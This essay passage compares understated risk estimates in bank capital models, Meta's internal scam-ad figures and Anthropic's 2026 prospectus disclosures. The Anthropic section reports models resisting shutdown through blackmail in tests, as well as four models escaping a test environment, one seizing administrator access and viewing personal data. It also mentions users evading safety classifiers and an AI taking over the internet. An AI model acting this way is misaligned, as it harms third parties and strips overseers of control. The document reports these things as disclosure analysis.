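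Banks that were short of capital might simply have had worse models. To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at banks near the boundary of the yellow zone. A bank just below the zone has good reason to report cautiously, because one more exception could bring extra scrutiny, but another exception matters less to a bank that already expects to be in the zone. Banks with four to eight exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer.

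That comparison is weaker than it seems, because only 24 observations fell in the yellow group and a model that has failed four times in nine months may just be bad and fail again. When the researchers narrowed the range to between two and seven past exceptions, a gap remained, with averages of 2.48 and 0.50, which partly answers the objection. They also found that reported VaR responded less to past market swings when a bank had little equity, as one would expect if the bank were choosing convenient assumptions about volatility. On balance, there is strong evidence that low capital precedes understated risk, but only more circumstantial evidence that the understatement was intentional.

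### Comparing estimates for the same borrower

Banks also estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year. Defaults are too rare and too slow for a daily backtest, but several banks often lend to the same borrower, so their estimates can be compared. The estimates should be similar, because the probability should depend on the borrower and not the lender.

In the United States, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 banks' risk estimates for syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly. It covered 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013 and measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for the same loan and quarter. On average, the bank with the lowest estimates was 25% below the median, and the bank with the highest was 69% above it.

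Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates of the probability of default. A Tier 1 ratio (core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets) one percentage point lower was associated with estimates 0.07 percentage points lower. Small differences matter because the rules use these estimates to set capital requirements. In the researchers' example, reducing an estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers a loan's risk weight from about 90% to 75%, so the bank needs about a sixth less capital for it. The association between low capital and low estimates was stronger for privately held borrowers, about which outsiders know less. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), the published version of the study, again found that banks with less capital reported lower risk.

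An earlier study, Firestone and Rezende's *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (2013), examined syndicated loans from nine large US banks. It also found that estimates varied widely, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. The two results are compatible, because a few outliers would be enough to show that banks differ. Outliers are less likely to explain the link with capital, which remained whichever bank Plosser and Santos left out.

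Comparing banks' risk estimates with each other cannot show which are right. If every bank understates the risk, the median is too low, and a bank whose estimate matches it will look honest. Researchers in Germany could avoid this problem because they could also see which borrowers defaulted.

In 2007 Germany adopted Basel II, a version of the capital standards that let banks use their own default estimates to set capital for loans. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks sampled in *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) chose to do so. These banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. For several years, a bank's estimates therefore determined the capital for only some of its loans. A firm that borrowed from two banks could have one loan whose capital depended on the lender's estimates and another whose capital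 did not.

For the same firm in the same year, banks' risk estimates were 22% to 29% lower when their capital requirements depended on those estimates, but the actual outcomes were worse.

| German loans, 2008–2012 | Capital depended on the estimate | Capital did not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual yearly default rate | 2.1%–3.0% | 1.9%–2.6% |
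| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates instead of the estimates would have raised the capital required for the first group of loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The order in which banks moved portfolios is unlikely to explain the result, because they had to begin with their best-tested models, which should have made the first group's estimates more accurate.

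### What the banks believed

The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they described as safer, which suggests that they knew more than they reported. An interest rate is an implied estimate of risk, and the lender loses money if it sets the rate too low. Other factors, such as collateral and competition, also affect rates, but when the researchers compared loans to the same firm, the rates on loans under the new system were still similar or higher. In the American data, Plosser and Santos found that a bank's default estimates explained less of the interest rates it charged if the bank had little capital.

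Banks could have understated risk without anyone falsifying a number. When an existing German loan moved to the new system, the bank did not significantly lower its estimate. The understatement was worse for new lending. In 2009, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues say their findings are not about outright fraud. They compare the pattern to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

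New York's investigators had two documents from Exxon with conflicting figures. An investigator at one of these banks might have found only one estimate, used throughout the bank and still too low. Comparing the estimates with defaults revealed the problem, but searching internal records would not have.

A change of method can have a larger effect than years of drift. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase adopted a new VaR model for its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits and had built up huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. In April the bank reported that the office's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May, after returning to the previous model, it revised that average to $129 million. Both figures covered the same positions, so the method accounts for the whole difference.

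The trades cost the bank about $6.2 billion, according to Begley and colleagues. That loss built up over months, so it doesn't show whether either model's one-day VaR was accurate. But the two averages show why outsiders need to know when a company changes its method. A bank can let readers tell a change in risk from a change in measurement by publishing the old and new figures side by side for at least one period, a comparison that Exxon's investors lacked.

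### Limits on internal models

The later Basel rules still allow internal models but restrict what banks can gain from them. One restriction is the output floor, which stops a bank's modelled capital requirement from falling below a fixed share of what a standard formula would give. This limits how much a bank can lower its requirement by understating risk, without anyone having to prove that it did so. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* lists the floor among the parts of the rules that the EU, the UK and the United States have implemented differently.

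Supervisors now also test individual trading desks. A desk that has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, must use the standard formula. Banks must also show that their models are built on adequate evidence. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's guidance, a risk factor generally doesn't qualify for modelling if the bank set its parameters by judgement.

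These limits have a drawback. Basel I, the first version of the standards, put loans into a few broad categories, so a bank could earn more by choosing the riskiest loans in each category without needing more capital. Basel II was meant to remove that incentive by making capital depend on each borrower's risk. Behn and colleagues nevertheless think simpler rules with less discretion might work better, because a supervisor can enforce them. A model that measures risk more finely is an improvement only if the bank has no reason to distort its estimates, or if someone can detect the distortion.

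### What carries over to AI

An AI developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe would fail the Basel test for modelling because it would rest almost entirely on judgement. A supervisor also could not backtest it. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1% a year and the developer estimates 0.01%, a hundred times too low. The probability of ten years without a disaster would be about 90% (0.99^10) at the true rate and 99.9% at the developer's, so a decade without one would hardly help anyone choose between the two.

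An observer would need about 300 years without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of one is below 1%, because a run that long would be less than 5% likely if the chance were 1%. For a chance of 0.1%, it would take about 3,000 years. Thirty developers could supply 300 years of experience in a decade, but only if they all ran the same risk, it stayed constant, and their failures were independent. In practice, developers replace their models several times a year and build them in similar ways.

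A disaster would be much more informative than a decade without one. If the developer's annual estimate of 0.01% were correct, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years would be about 0.1%, so a single disaster would be strong evidence that the estimate was too low. But that evidence would come only after the damage that the estimate was supposed to help prevent.

Small incidents are frequent enough to backtest. Suppose a developer expects 12 cases a year in which users get past a particular safeguard, and it records 24. If the cases are independent and 12 was the right expectation, the chance of recording 24 or more is about one in 700. One year of data is enough to show that the forecast was wrong or that conditions had changed.

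Misuse incidents are harder to count than trading losses. A trading loss appears in a bank's accounts whether or not anyone looks for it, but a developer has to detect a misuse incident before it can record one. A developer that monitored its users less closely would find fewer incidents and might seem to have forecast them well. Applying the Basel rule that a missing result counts as an exception would be a useful precaution, because a developer could no longer improve its record by not looking for incidents.

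Even a good record on small incidents would be weak evidence about large ones. The banks in Begley and colleagues' sample had fewer exceptions than expected for five years before the crisis, and that record would have badly misled a supervisor who relied on it in 2006. Catastrophes may also have different kinds of causes from routine incidents, so estimating the risk of catastrophe from routine incidents would require a theory of how the two are connected.

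Estimates can be compared without waiting for a disaster or a long record. Developers have no equivalent of a shared borrower, but they could use a hypothetical case. Plosser and Santos mention that Britain's Financial Services Authority found differences between banks in 2012 by using a hypothetical portfolio of loans. Several developers could likewise estimate the probability and cost of one common scenario. The scenario would have to specify the model and its safeguards, because the chance of misuse depends on both, whereas a borrower's chance of default is the same whichever bank lends the money. Without those details, differences in safety would look like differences in candour.

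In the German evidence, the same banks produced estimates that were too low where capital requirements depended on them and roughly accurate or slightly too high where they did not. If a law tied an AI developer's obligations to its own estimate of risk, later estimates might also fall, even if nobody at the company lied. An estimate that staff made before anything depended on it would therefore be a better starting point for comparison.

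## Meta's internal figures on scam advertising

In November 2025 Reuters published internal figures from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, on what the company earned from fraudulent advertising and what it expected to pay in fines. Meta's staff made the estimates to plan budgets and enforcement, so they had less reason to skew them than a bank has when its capital requirement depends on its estimates. The articles, which won a Pulitzer Prize, appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

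Meta's figures concern fraud by advertisers, who bought ads for fake investments and fake shops, rather than harm caused by AI models. The case is still the closest available because Meta is also an AI developer, and no other developer's private estimate of what a harm would cost it in penalties appears to have become public.

### What Meta's staff estimated

Late in 2024, Meta staff projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. This category included ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products. For the narrower category of "higher risk" scam ads, which showed clear signs of fraud, staff estimated that users saw 15 billion a day and that Meta earned about $7 billion a year from them.

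In one document, staff also treated regulatory fines as certain and estimated them at up to $1 billion. In another, from November 2024, they calculated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried "higher legal risk", an amount that almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to force them.

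The $1 billion is an estimate of the company's loss, and the loss to third parties is far less certain. In May 2025, Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms* (Lennett, 2026) reports an estimate that Americans lose more than $119 billion a year to scams of every kind. A third of that would be about $40 billion. The article also reports that consumers lost at least $2.7 billion to scams on all social media between 2021 and 2023, or $0.9 billion a year. Neither figure measures Meta's share properly, because the first assumes that scams involving its platforms cause average losses and the second is a minimum.

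According to a February 2025 document, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of total revenue in the first half of that year. That came to about $135 million, less than 4% of what Meta earned in six months from the riskier scam ads. The limit also covered revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake.

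Another rule contains no dollar figures but implies an estimate of the relative cost of two mistakes. Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems predicted fraud with at least 95% certainty. If a company can only ban a suspect or do nothing, it should ban when the expected cost of keeping a fraudulent advertiser exceeds the expected cost of banning an honest one. A 95% threshold makes sense if banning an honest advertiser costs the company 19 times as much as keeping a fraudulent one (0.95 ÷ 0.05). Meta could also charge suspects more in its ad auctions, so 19 is only a rough guide to how it weighed the two mistakes.

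Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. This share can fall without any drop in fraud if total revenue grows. Meta reported total revenue of $164.5 billion in 2024 and $201.0 billion in 2025. If income from banned ads had stayed at $16.6 billion, its share would still have fallen from 10.1% to 8.3%, almost two-thirds of the reduction planned for 2025.

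### Meta's reply

Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the company later found that the true share was lower, because the estimate included many legitimate ads. He declined to give the new figure. He also denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced, and said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

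Stone may be right about the 10.1%, but correcting it would probably not change how the revenue compares with the fines. About 94% of the $16.6 billion would have to come from legitimate ads for the revenue to fall to $1 billion, as would 86% of the narrower $7 billion estimate. At Meta's operating margin of about 41% in early 2026, $7 billion of revenue would still produce about $2.8 billion of profit a year.

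The company's targets partly support what Stone said about the 0.15% figure. At 2025 revenue levels, reaching the 7.3% target meant giving up about $1.9 billion a year, several times what a strict 0.15% limit would have allowed. The limit may have applied to only one team's actions, or managers may have expected to relax it.

Meta has also said publicly that it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew*. That number cannot be compared directly with the internal estimate of 15 billion a day, because Meta counted ads for the first and ad views for the second, and a single ad can reach millions of people. User reports of scam ads, which Stone said had fallen by 58% in 18 months, are closer to a measure of harm, although people may also stop reporting if they think nobody will respond.

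### The figures beside the annual report

Meta filed its annual report for 2024 in January 2025, soon after staff had made most of these estimates. The report's risk factors cover the same subjects but give no amounts.

| Subject | Internal documents | Risk factors for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Income from scams and banned goods | 10.1% of 2024 revenue | Misuse has occurred and will continue, including "improper advertising practices" |
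| Penalties | Certain, and up to $1 billion | Misuse "could subject us to monetary penalties and damages" |
| Enforcement | Actions may cost no more than 0.15% of revenue (February 2025) | Meta is making "significant investments" but sometimes fails to enforce its policies |
| Advertisers in China | About 19% of their spending was on banned ads | Meta earns "meaningful revenue" through a few resellers, which governments could cut off |

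The documents prove that someone at Meta had a figure for income from scam advertising before the company filed its report, but not that the figure was right or that the people who wrote the risk factors had seen it. The figure also doesn't contradict the report's passage on misuse, which would be consistent with the facts whether that income was 1% or 10% of the total.

The difference on penalties looks sharper, because staff wrote that fines were certain while the company told investors only that they could happen. But Reuters does not date the document with the $1 billion estimate, so it may be later than the annual report. A fine of that size would have been only 0.6% of Meta's 2024 revenue. Shareholders had more to lose if regulators forced the company to give up the ads. On that point, Stone referred Reuters to a later filing in which Meta warned that its efforts against illicit advertising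 reduced revenue and that the future effect "may be material". Meta had therefore disclosed the larger risk, but investors could not tell how much revenue it might lose.

The 0.15% limit on enforcement came after the annual report, so it is not evidence against the filing. The November 2024 document about waiting for regulators is better evidence because it predates the report. It fits poorly with the impression that "significant investments" might give, but a company can spend heavily on enforcement and still refuse to do more until it is forced to.

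Meta reported in its accounts that advertisers in China had spent $18.4 billion in 2024, but did not disclose that it attributed more than $3 billion of this to scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team reduced the share of banned ads from 19% to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then asked the team to pause after what one document called "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive), and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that Meta had always intended the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered it to disband. The team's work had shown Meta that it could halve the share of banned ads, and how much revenue it could lose by doing so.

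The wording changed little after the leak. In a sentence about fraudulent advertising and other content, the 2024 report said that the business exposed Meta to "claims". Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for early 2026, said "claims and inquiries".

In the same quarterly report, Meta estimated that less than 5% of the daily users it counted were made up only of accounts that broke its rules, such as bots. It explained that the estimate relied on a limited sample and considerable judgment, and that a new method had increased it. Meta could have published a range for revenue from banned ads with the same caveats, so the difficulty of measuring that revenue is a weak reason for giving no amount.

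### Warning of a risk that has already happened

In July 2019 the SEC accused Facebook, as Meta was then called, of describing a risk as hypothetical after it had happened. The agency alleged that the company had known since 2015 that a researcher had improperly passed the data of tens of millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. For more than two years, Facebook kept telling investors that someone "may" misuse its users' data. The company paid $100 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the allegations.

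The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied the same reasoning to Alphabet, Google's parent company, in *In re Alphabet* (2021). In 2018, Google found a software bug that exposed private data on its social network, Google+. Staff warned executives in a memo that disclosing the bug would probably attract regulators' attention. Alphabet said in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The court allowed shareholders to sue over those reports, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million.

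In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed a similar suit by Facebook's shareholders over Cambridge Analytica to proceed. Facebook argued that it had warned about harm to its business, which had not yet occurred when it filed the report. The majority replied that the company had presented the misuse of data itself as hypothetical, which could mislead investors even if the damage to its reputation came later. One judge dissented on this point. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, but after oral argument in November 2024 it dismissed the case without explaining why. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore stands, but it doesn't bind courts in the rest of the country.

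Other courts are still working out how far the rule extends. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers. He found the company's general warnings about cyberattacks sufficient and did not require it to update them after two earlier incidents. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. But in August 2025 the federal appeals court in New York revived part of a suit against the exercise-bike maker Peloton, whose investors said it had warned that it might have excess inventory when it already did.

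Meta's 2024 risk factors largely satisfy the Ninth Circuit's rule. The company wrote that it had "experienced" misuse and expected more, an admission missing in the Cambridge Analytica case. The rule requires a company to admit that an event happened, but not to convey how often or at what cost. An AI developer that knew of one serious misuse of its model could comply by writing that misuse "has occurred", even if its staff privately expected a hundred more.

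The rule is less clear about fines. A literal reading would not cover a fine that staff consider certain but that has not yet happened. But in a 2021 case about the drug maker Keryx, the federal appeals court in Boston suggested that a warning can also mislead if the company knows the danger is almost certain. If other courts took that view, an internal probability close to 100% could make the word "could" misleading, provided the fine was large enough to be material.

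### What regulators, politicians and courts have done

The SEC was already investigating Meta over ads for financial scams before the leak, according to the documents. After the first article, two US senators asked the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate and take "vigorous enforcement action where appropriate". In a February 2026 letter, the Office of Rep. Amo (2026) asked Meta for some of the figures that would help outsiders check its claims, including how many people worked on preventing scams and how often it responded to complaints.

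In April 2026 the Consumer Federation of America filed a class action in Washington, DC, that relied heavily on the Reuters reports. It accuses Meta of overstating its efforts against scams and leaving out facts that would have changed how users saw the platforms. As Lennett explains, the complaint also cites a report that Meta removed fraudulent ads from its public Ad Library, where Japanese regulators were looking for scams. Meta allegedly made this part of a "global playbook" for dealing with regulators. If so, an outsider using the library to check the company's claims would have found less fraud than users were seeing.

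In July, Facebook users trying to keep another suit over scam ads alive told the Ninth Circuit that Meta can keep scammers out (MediaPost, *Facebook Users To Court*, 2026). Three people who say they lost money to cryptocurrency schemes sued Meta in September (MediaPost, *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams*, 2026). The same month, Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of protecting users from all misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). Rhode Island sued Meta on October 22, alleging that the company had helped create scam ads and profited from them (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026).

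These consumer cases are mainly about what Meta owed its users, so even if the plaintiffs win, that might not show that Meta misled investors. The outcomes could still help show whether Meta's internal estimate of fines was accurate. Poland has asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250 million, or about $279 million, according to IBTimes UK. If the Commission agreed, that fine alone would equal more than a quarter of the $1 billion estimate.

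### Leaked documents as evidence

Leaked documents can reveal estimates that a company would never publish, but they are not a random sample. The leaker chooses what to copy and journalists choose what to report, and both are more likely to pick a striking figure than a dull one. The published estimates will therefore probably make a company look worse than its full records would. The Reuters reports include some evidence in Meta's favor, such as managers congratulating staff for reducing scams, but readers cannot tell how much more there was.

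Context is often missing too. Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg had told the China team or what the "Integrity Strategy pivot" in the same document was. A figure may come from a draft that managers rejected or a forecast they later replaced, as Stone said of the 10.1%. New York's case against Exxon, for example, looked weaker once planners had explained the carbon costs under oath. Nobody has yet questioned Meta's staff in public about these estimates, so the documents are still preliminary evidence.

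Evidence from outside Meta can fill some of the gaps. A Reuters reporter placed ads promising a 10% weekly return, and they reached more than 20,000 users. This test confirmed that such ads could get through, but it didn't measure how much Meta earned from them. A British regulator, without relying on Meta's own records, found that the company's products were involved in 54% of losses from payment scams in 2023.

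Leaks also give companies a reason to stop writing estimates down. Meta tells investors that it has faced lawsuits and government inquiries since a former employee released internal documents in 2021. Its employees still produced such estimates for four more years, probably because the company could not forecast revenue or plan enforcement without them. An AI developer can run its business without estimating the cost of a catastrophe, so the fear of leaks might be enough to keep it from making an estimate. Whistleblower protections, which California has extended to some AI employees, help only if there is an estimate to reveal.

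## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus

Leaked documents revealed the amounts that Meta had left out of its risk factors, but outsiders have no internal estimate from Anthropic to compare with its very long disclosure. Anthropic gave the SEC a confidential draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on June 1, 2026, and made the filing public on October 26. A company files an S-1 before it first sells shares to the American public, and the main part of the document is the prospectus, which goes to investors. Anthropic amended the filing on November 2 and 10, set a price of $83 a share on November 18, and began trading the next day.

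The risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, and International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* puts them at more than 70,000 words. SEC staff review such filings and ask questions, but according to the cover page, the agency has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Investors therefore cannot treat the review as a check on whether the warnings match what Anthropic's researchers expect.

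### Risks described in words

Anthropic tells investors that criminals could use AI "to conduct cyberattacks or to design biological weapons", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Its defenses include classifiers, which are automated filters for dangerous requests and answers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that people may get around these filters, or that someone may switch them off by accident. Anthropic also describes a case from September 2025, when it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 targets. A "limited number" of the attempts succeeded. With an exact number, investors could have calculated the success rate of this campaign, but they would still have had no information about campaigns that Anthropic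 failed to detect.

Anthropic is less specific about misaligned behavior, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developer or user. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, in International Business Times Australia, quotes the company as writing that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". The company also warned that models might resist being shut down, even by using blackmail.

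Press accounts differ on whether Anthropic presented this as something that has already happened. International Business Times UK describes the warning as one about future systems, while International Business Times Australia cites reports that some models have already shown "self-preserving" behavior. That difference could matter in court after the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Facebook. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 model often attempted blackmail in a fictional test scenario. A purely hypothetical warning would have omitted that result, although investors could have read about it elsewhere.

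People could also lose control of AI gradually. Anthropic uses its models to help build their successors, and it warned that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News. New models might arrive too quickly for the company to test them properly.

The prospectus is most detailed about tests that had already gone wrong. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that an error during cybersecurity testing with an outside partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Four models got out and reached real computer systems. One of them, unable to complete its task, found a stored password, took administrator control of another organization's system, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and had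 found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight.

The passages quoted in the press give neither a probability nor a dollar cost for any future harm of these kinds.

| Subject | Figures reported | What an estimate would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | About 30 targets in one campaign | The number of campaigns expected in a year, and the damage from each |
| Misaligned behavior | None | How often it occurs in ordinary use, and what it costs |
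| Loss of control | None | A probability, a period and a loss |
| Models leaving a test environment | Four models, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours | The number of tests run, and the cost of each failure |

Four escapes would be alarming in 40 tests and much less so in 40,000. With the total number of tests, an outsider could calculate a failure rate and check it again the next year, as supervisors do with banks' trading losses.

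### Amounts in the filing

Anthropic was far more exact about what it has promised to pay. The table of contractual obligations was blank in the first draft, five confidential amendments and the October filing, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). The company filled it in on November 2, with a total of $895.4 billion. By November 10 it reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

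Some of Anthropic's agreements set no fixed amount, and it estimated that it might pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under them. It left that range out of the total. Such a range is easier to produce than one for a catastrophe, because the company can read its contracts and plan how much computing it will use. But the range shows that Anthropic can publish an estimate of an amount it doesn't know exactly.

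Anthropic's accounts also include an estimate of the value of its convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) and similar instruments, which depends on the company's entire future. A rise in that value accounted for about $94.3 billion of the $104 billion net loss Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026. In principle, the value reflects the chance of a disaster that would ruin the company. Accountants could start from what investors had recently paid for a stake in Anthropic, but no investor has bought or sold the risk of disaster on its own.

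The $1.5 billion copyright settlement is small compared with these commitments. Tod Cohen, a lawyer quoted by Mint, said in 2025 that it came to less than 1% of Anthropic's valuation. It is about 0.1% of the roughly $1.5 trillion valuation implied by the listing price.

The draft gave no amount for safety work, and reports on the public version do not mention one. Hindustan Times reports a $200 million commitment to work with governments on how AI changes economies, but that is money for studying one effect of AI, not an estimate of the damage.

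Anthropic also disclosed a cost without giving a dollar figure. It delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building its next base model, by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. Like a safety budget, the delay doesn't show whose losses the managers had in mind, since a thief could sell the model to a competitor, which would hurt Anthropic, or use it to attack other people.

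An outsider can use the published amounts to estimate how much one kind of incident could cost the company, but would have to guess its probability. Suppose regulators responded to a serious accident by stopping all of Anthropic's sales for three months. Based on third-quarter revenue, the company would lose roughly $17 billion, or a little over 1% of its value. It would still owe about $18 billion for computing and leases, the quarterly average for the year to September 2027. At the end of June it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, so it could probably survive the interruption if its customers came back.

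### Lawsuits, indemnities and the FTC

Anthropic expects people to sue over harm done by AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company gave this warning in its draft prospectus. International Business Times UK reports that the harms Anthropic had in mind include bodily harm, damage to expensive equipment and the release of hazardous substances.

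How much of that damage Anthropic would pay for depends partly on whether an AI system is a product or a service, which the company calls unsettled. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, whereas a service provider is usually liable only if it was careless. The same accident could therefore cost Anthropic a great deal under one rule and nothing under the other, even though the victims' loss would be the same.

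Because the indemnities that Sellers reported are uncapped, only the company's value limits what Anthropic could pay, and that value depends on what an analyst counts. The $1.5 trillion figure includes employees' stock options and restricted shares. Observer counts only the shares outstanding after the offering and gets about $1.02 trillion at $78 a share. The same count would give about $1.09 trillion at $83.

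In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic a civil investigative demand, which is a compulsory request for information. Almazora reports that it covers consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. The demand contains no accusation against the company, and the reports don't attach any amount of money to it. It matters for comparing estimates because the FTC can ask for internal documents that investors never see, and so may be the first outsider to read any estimate Anthropic has written of what a safety failure would cost.

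A lawsuit could have a similar effect. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. To prove the companies knew, the groups would probably need internal risk estimates, and they could ask a court to order the companies to release them if the case gets that far.

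### What staff and executives have said

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. In September 2026 he publicly agreed with a researcher who had just quit the company. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put his own estimate of the chance of this happening within the decade above 10%, according to The State of AI, a news site.

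This estimate is more useful than a bare percentage because it has a time limit, but the limit is ambiguous. The 10% works out to about 1% a year if Hubinger meant the next ten years, or about 2.4% a year if he meant before the end of 2030.

On either reading, his estimate covers models built by every AI developer, including OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic. If Anthropic's models accounted for a quarter of the danger, the chance that they would cause human extinction would be 2.5%. Shareholders would lose everything whichever company was responsible, so one could multiply the full 10% by $1.5 trillion and get an expected company loss of $150 billion. But nobody would be left to bear that loss, and it would be a tiny part of the harm.

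The estimate also leaves out the disasters that matter most to a finance department, such as an accident that kills hundreds of people and bankrupts the developer. Of two people who both put extinction at 10%, one might think smaller disasters are very likely to come first, while the other might expect no warning. Their estimates of the company's loss over the next five years would differ widely.

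Hubinger wrote "we" about the belief but gave the percentage as his own. The percentage would become a company estimate if managers adopted it, for example by using it to set a budget or decide whether to release a model. The estimate of fines by Meta's staff was better evidence of what the company expected because it appeared in planning documents.

His other remark may matter more to an investor. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. His colleagues could confirm or deny this claim about the state of the company's work. In the filing, according to NDTV Profit, Anthropic said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate. It could honestly say this whether or not it had a finished plan.

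Amodei's warnings are more specific than the risk factors in some ways. In September 2026 he warned that an AI able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet could exist within six to twelve months, according to Boston 25 News. The filing contains a similar warning, that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", but the quoted passage has no date. People can check Amodei's forecast by September 2027, though it covers only what AI will be able to do, and he did not say how likely such a takeover was. His earlier 25% estimate, as reported, had no date.

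In an essay that month, Amodei also called for the whole industry to slow down. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down further unless its competitors do. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The two positions are compatible if the company expects to become confident fairly quickly. If it doesn't, the promise could cost shareholders far more than a one-month delay would, and the investors who bought at $83 committed their money before he made it.

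### Unusually stark, or played down?

Most reporters found the filing startling. Hindustan Times called it one of the wildest prospectuses of the decade. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor who specializes in technology, told CBS News that the risk was a question of governance with consequences for society, "not an ordinary technology risk." The investment analyst Trevor Noren told the Los Angeles Times that he was more concerned about whether misbehaving models would stop the company from growing (*Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026).

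Mowshowitz concluded the opposite after a close reading. He says Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

These judgments differ mainly because Hsu compares Anthropic with other technology companies, while Mowshowitz compares it with his own view of the danger and with the company's stated mission. The filing is unusual by Hsu's standard. Mowshowitz's standard comes closer to measuring the gap between what Anthropic believes and what it discloses, and the filing's wording partly supports him. Anthropic wrote that concerns about catastrophe had come from people "both within our organization" and outside it. Investors can learn from this that some employees are worried, but not whether the company agrees with them. However, Anthropic is playing down the danger only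 if it privately holds a darker view, and a few employees' public statements are not enough to establish that.

Mowshowitz has a stronger point about the conditions attached to the warning. Anthropic says that advanced AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it operate with great autonomy. He finds that the company's main business plan is for AI to do the work of improving AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. That plan seems to require giving models more autonomy, so an investor who thought great autonomy was unlikely would underestimate the risk.

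The number of pages spent on risks is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. Jay Ritter, who studies new listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks. SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News, or about 15% of its prospectus, compared with 28% of Anthropic's. But SpaceX also had to describe businesses other than AI, such as rocket launches and satellite internet. A short disclosure can also matter more than a long one. For example, SpaceX's admission that it had already lost access to some markets gave investors a fact they could check.

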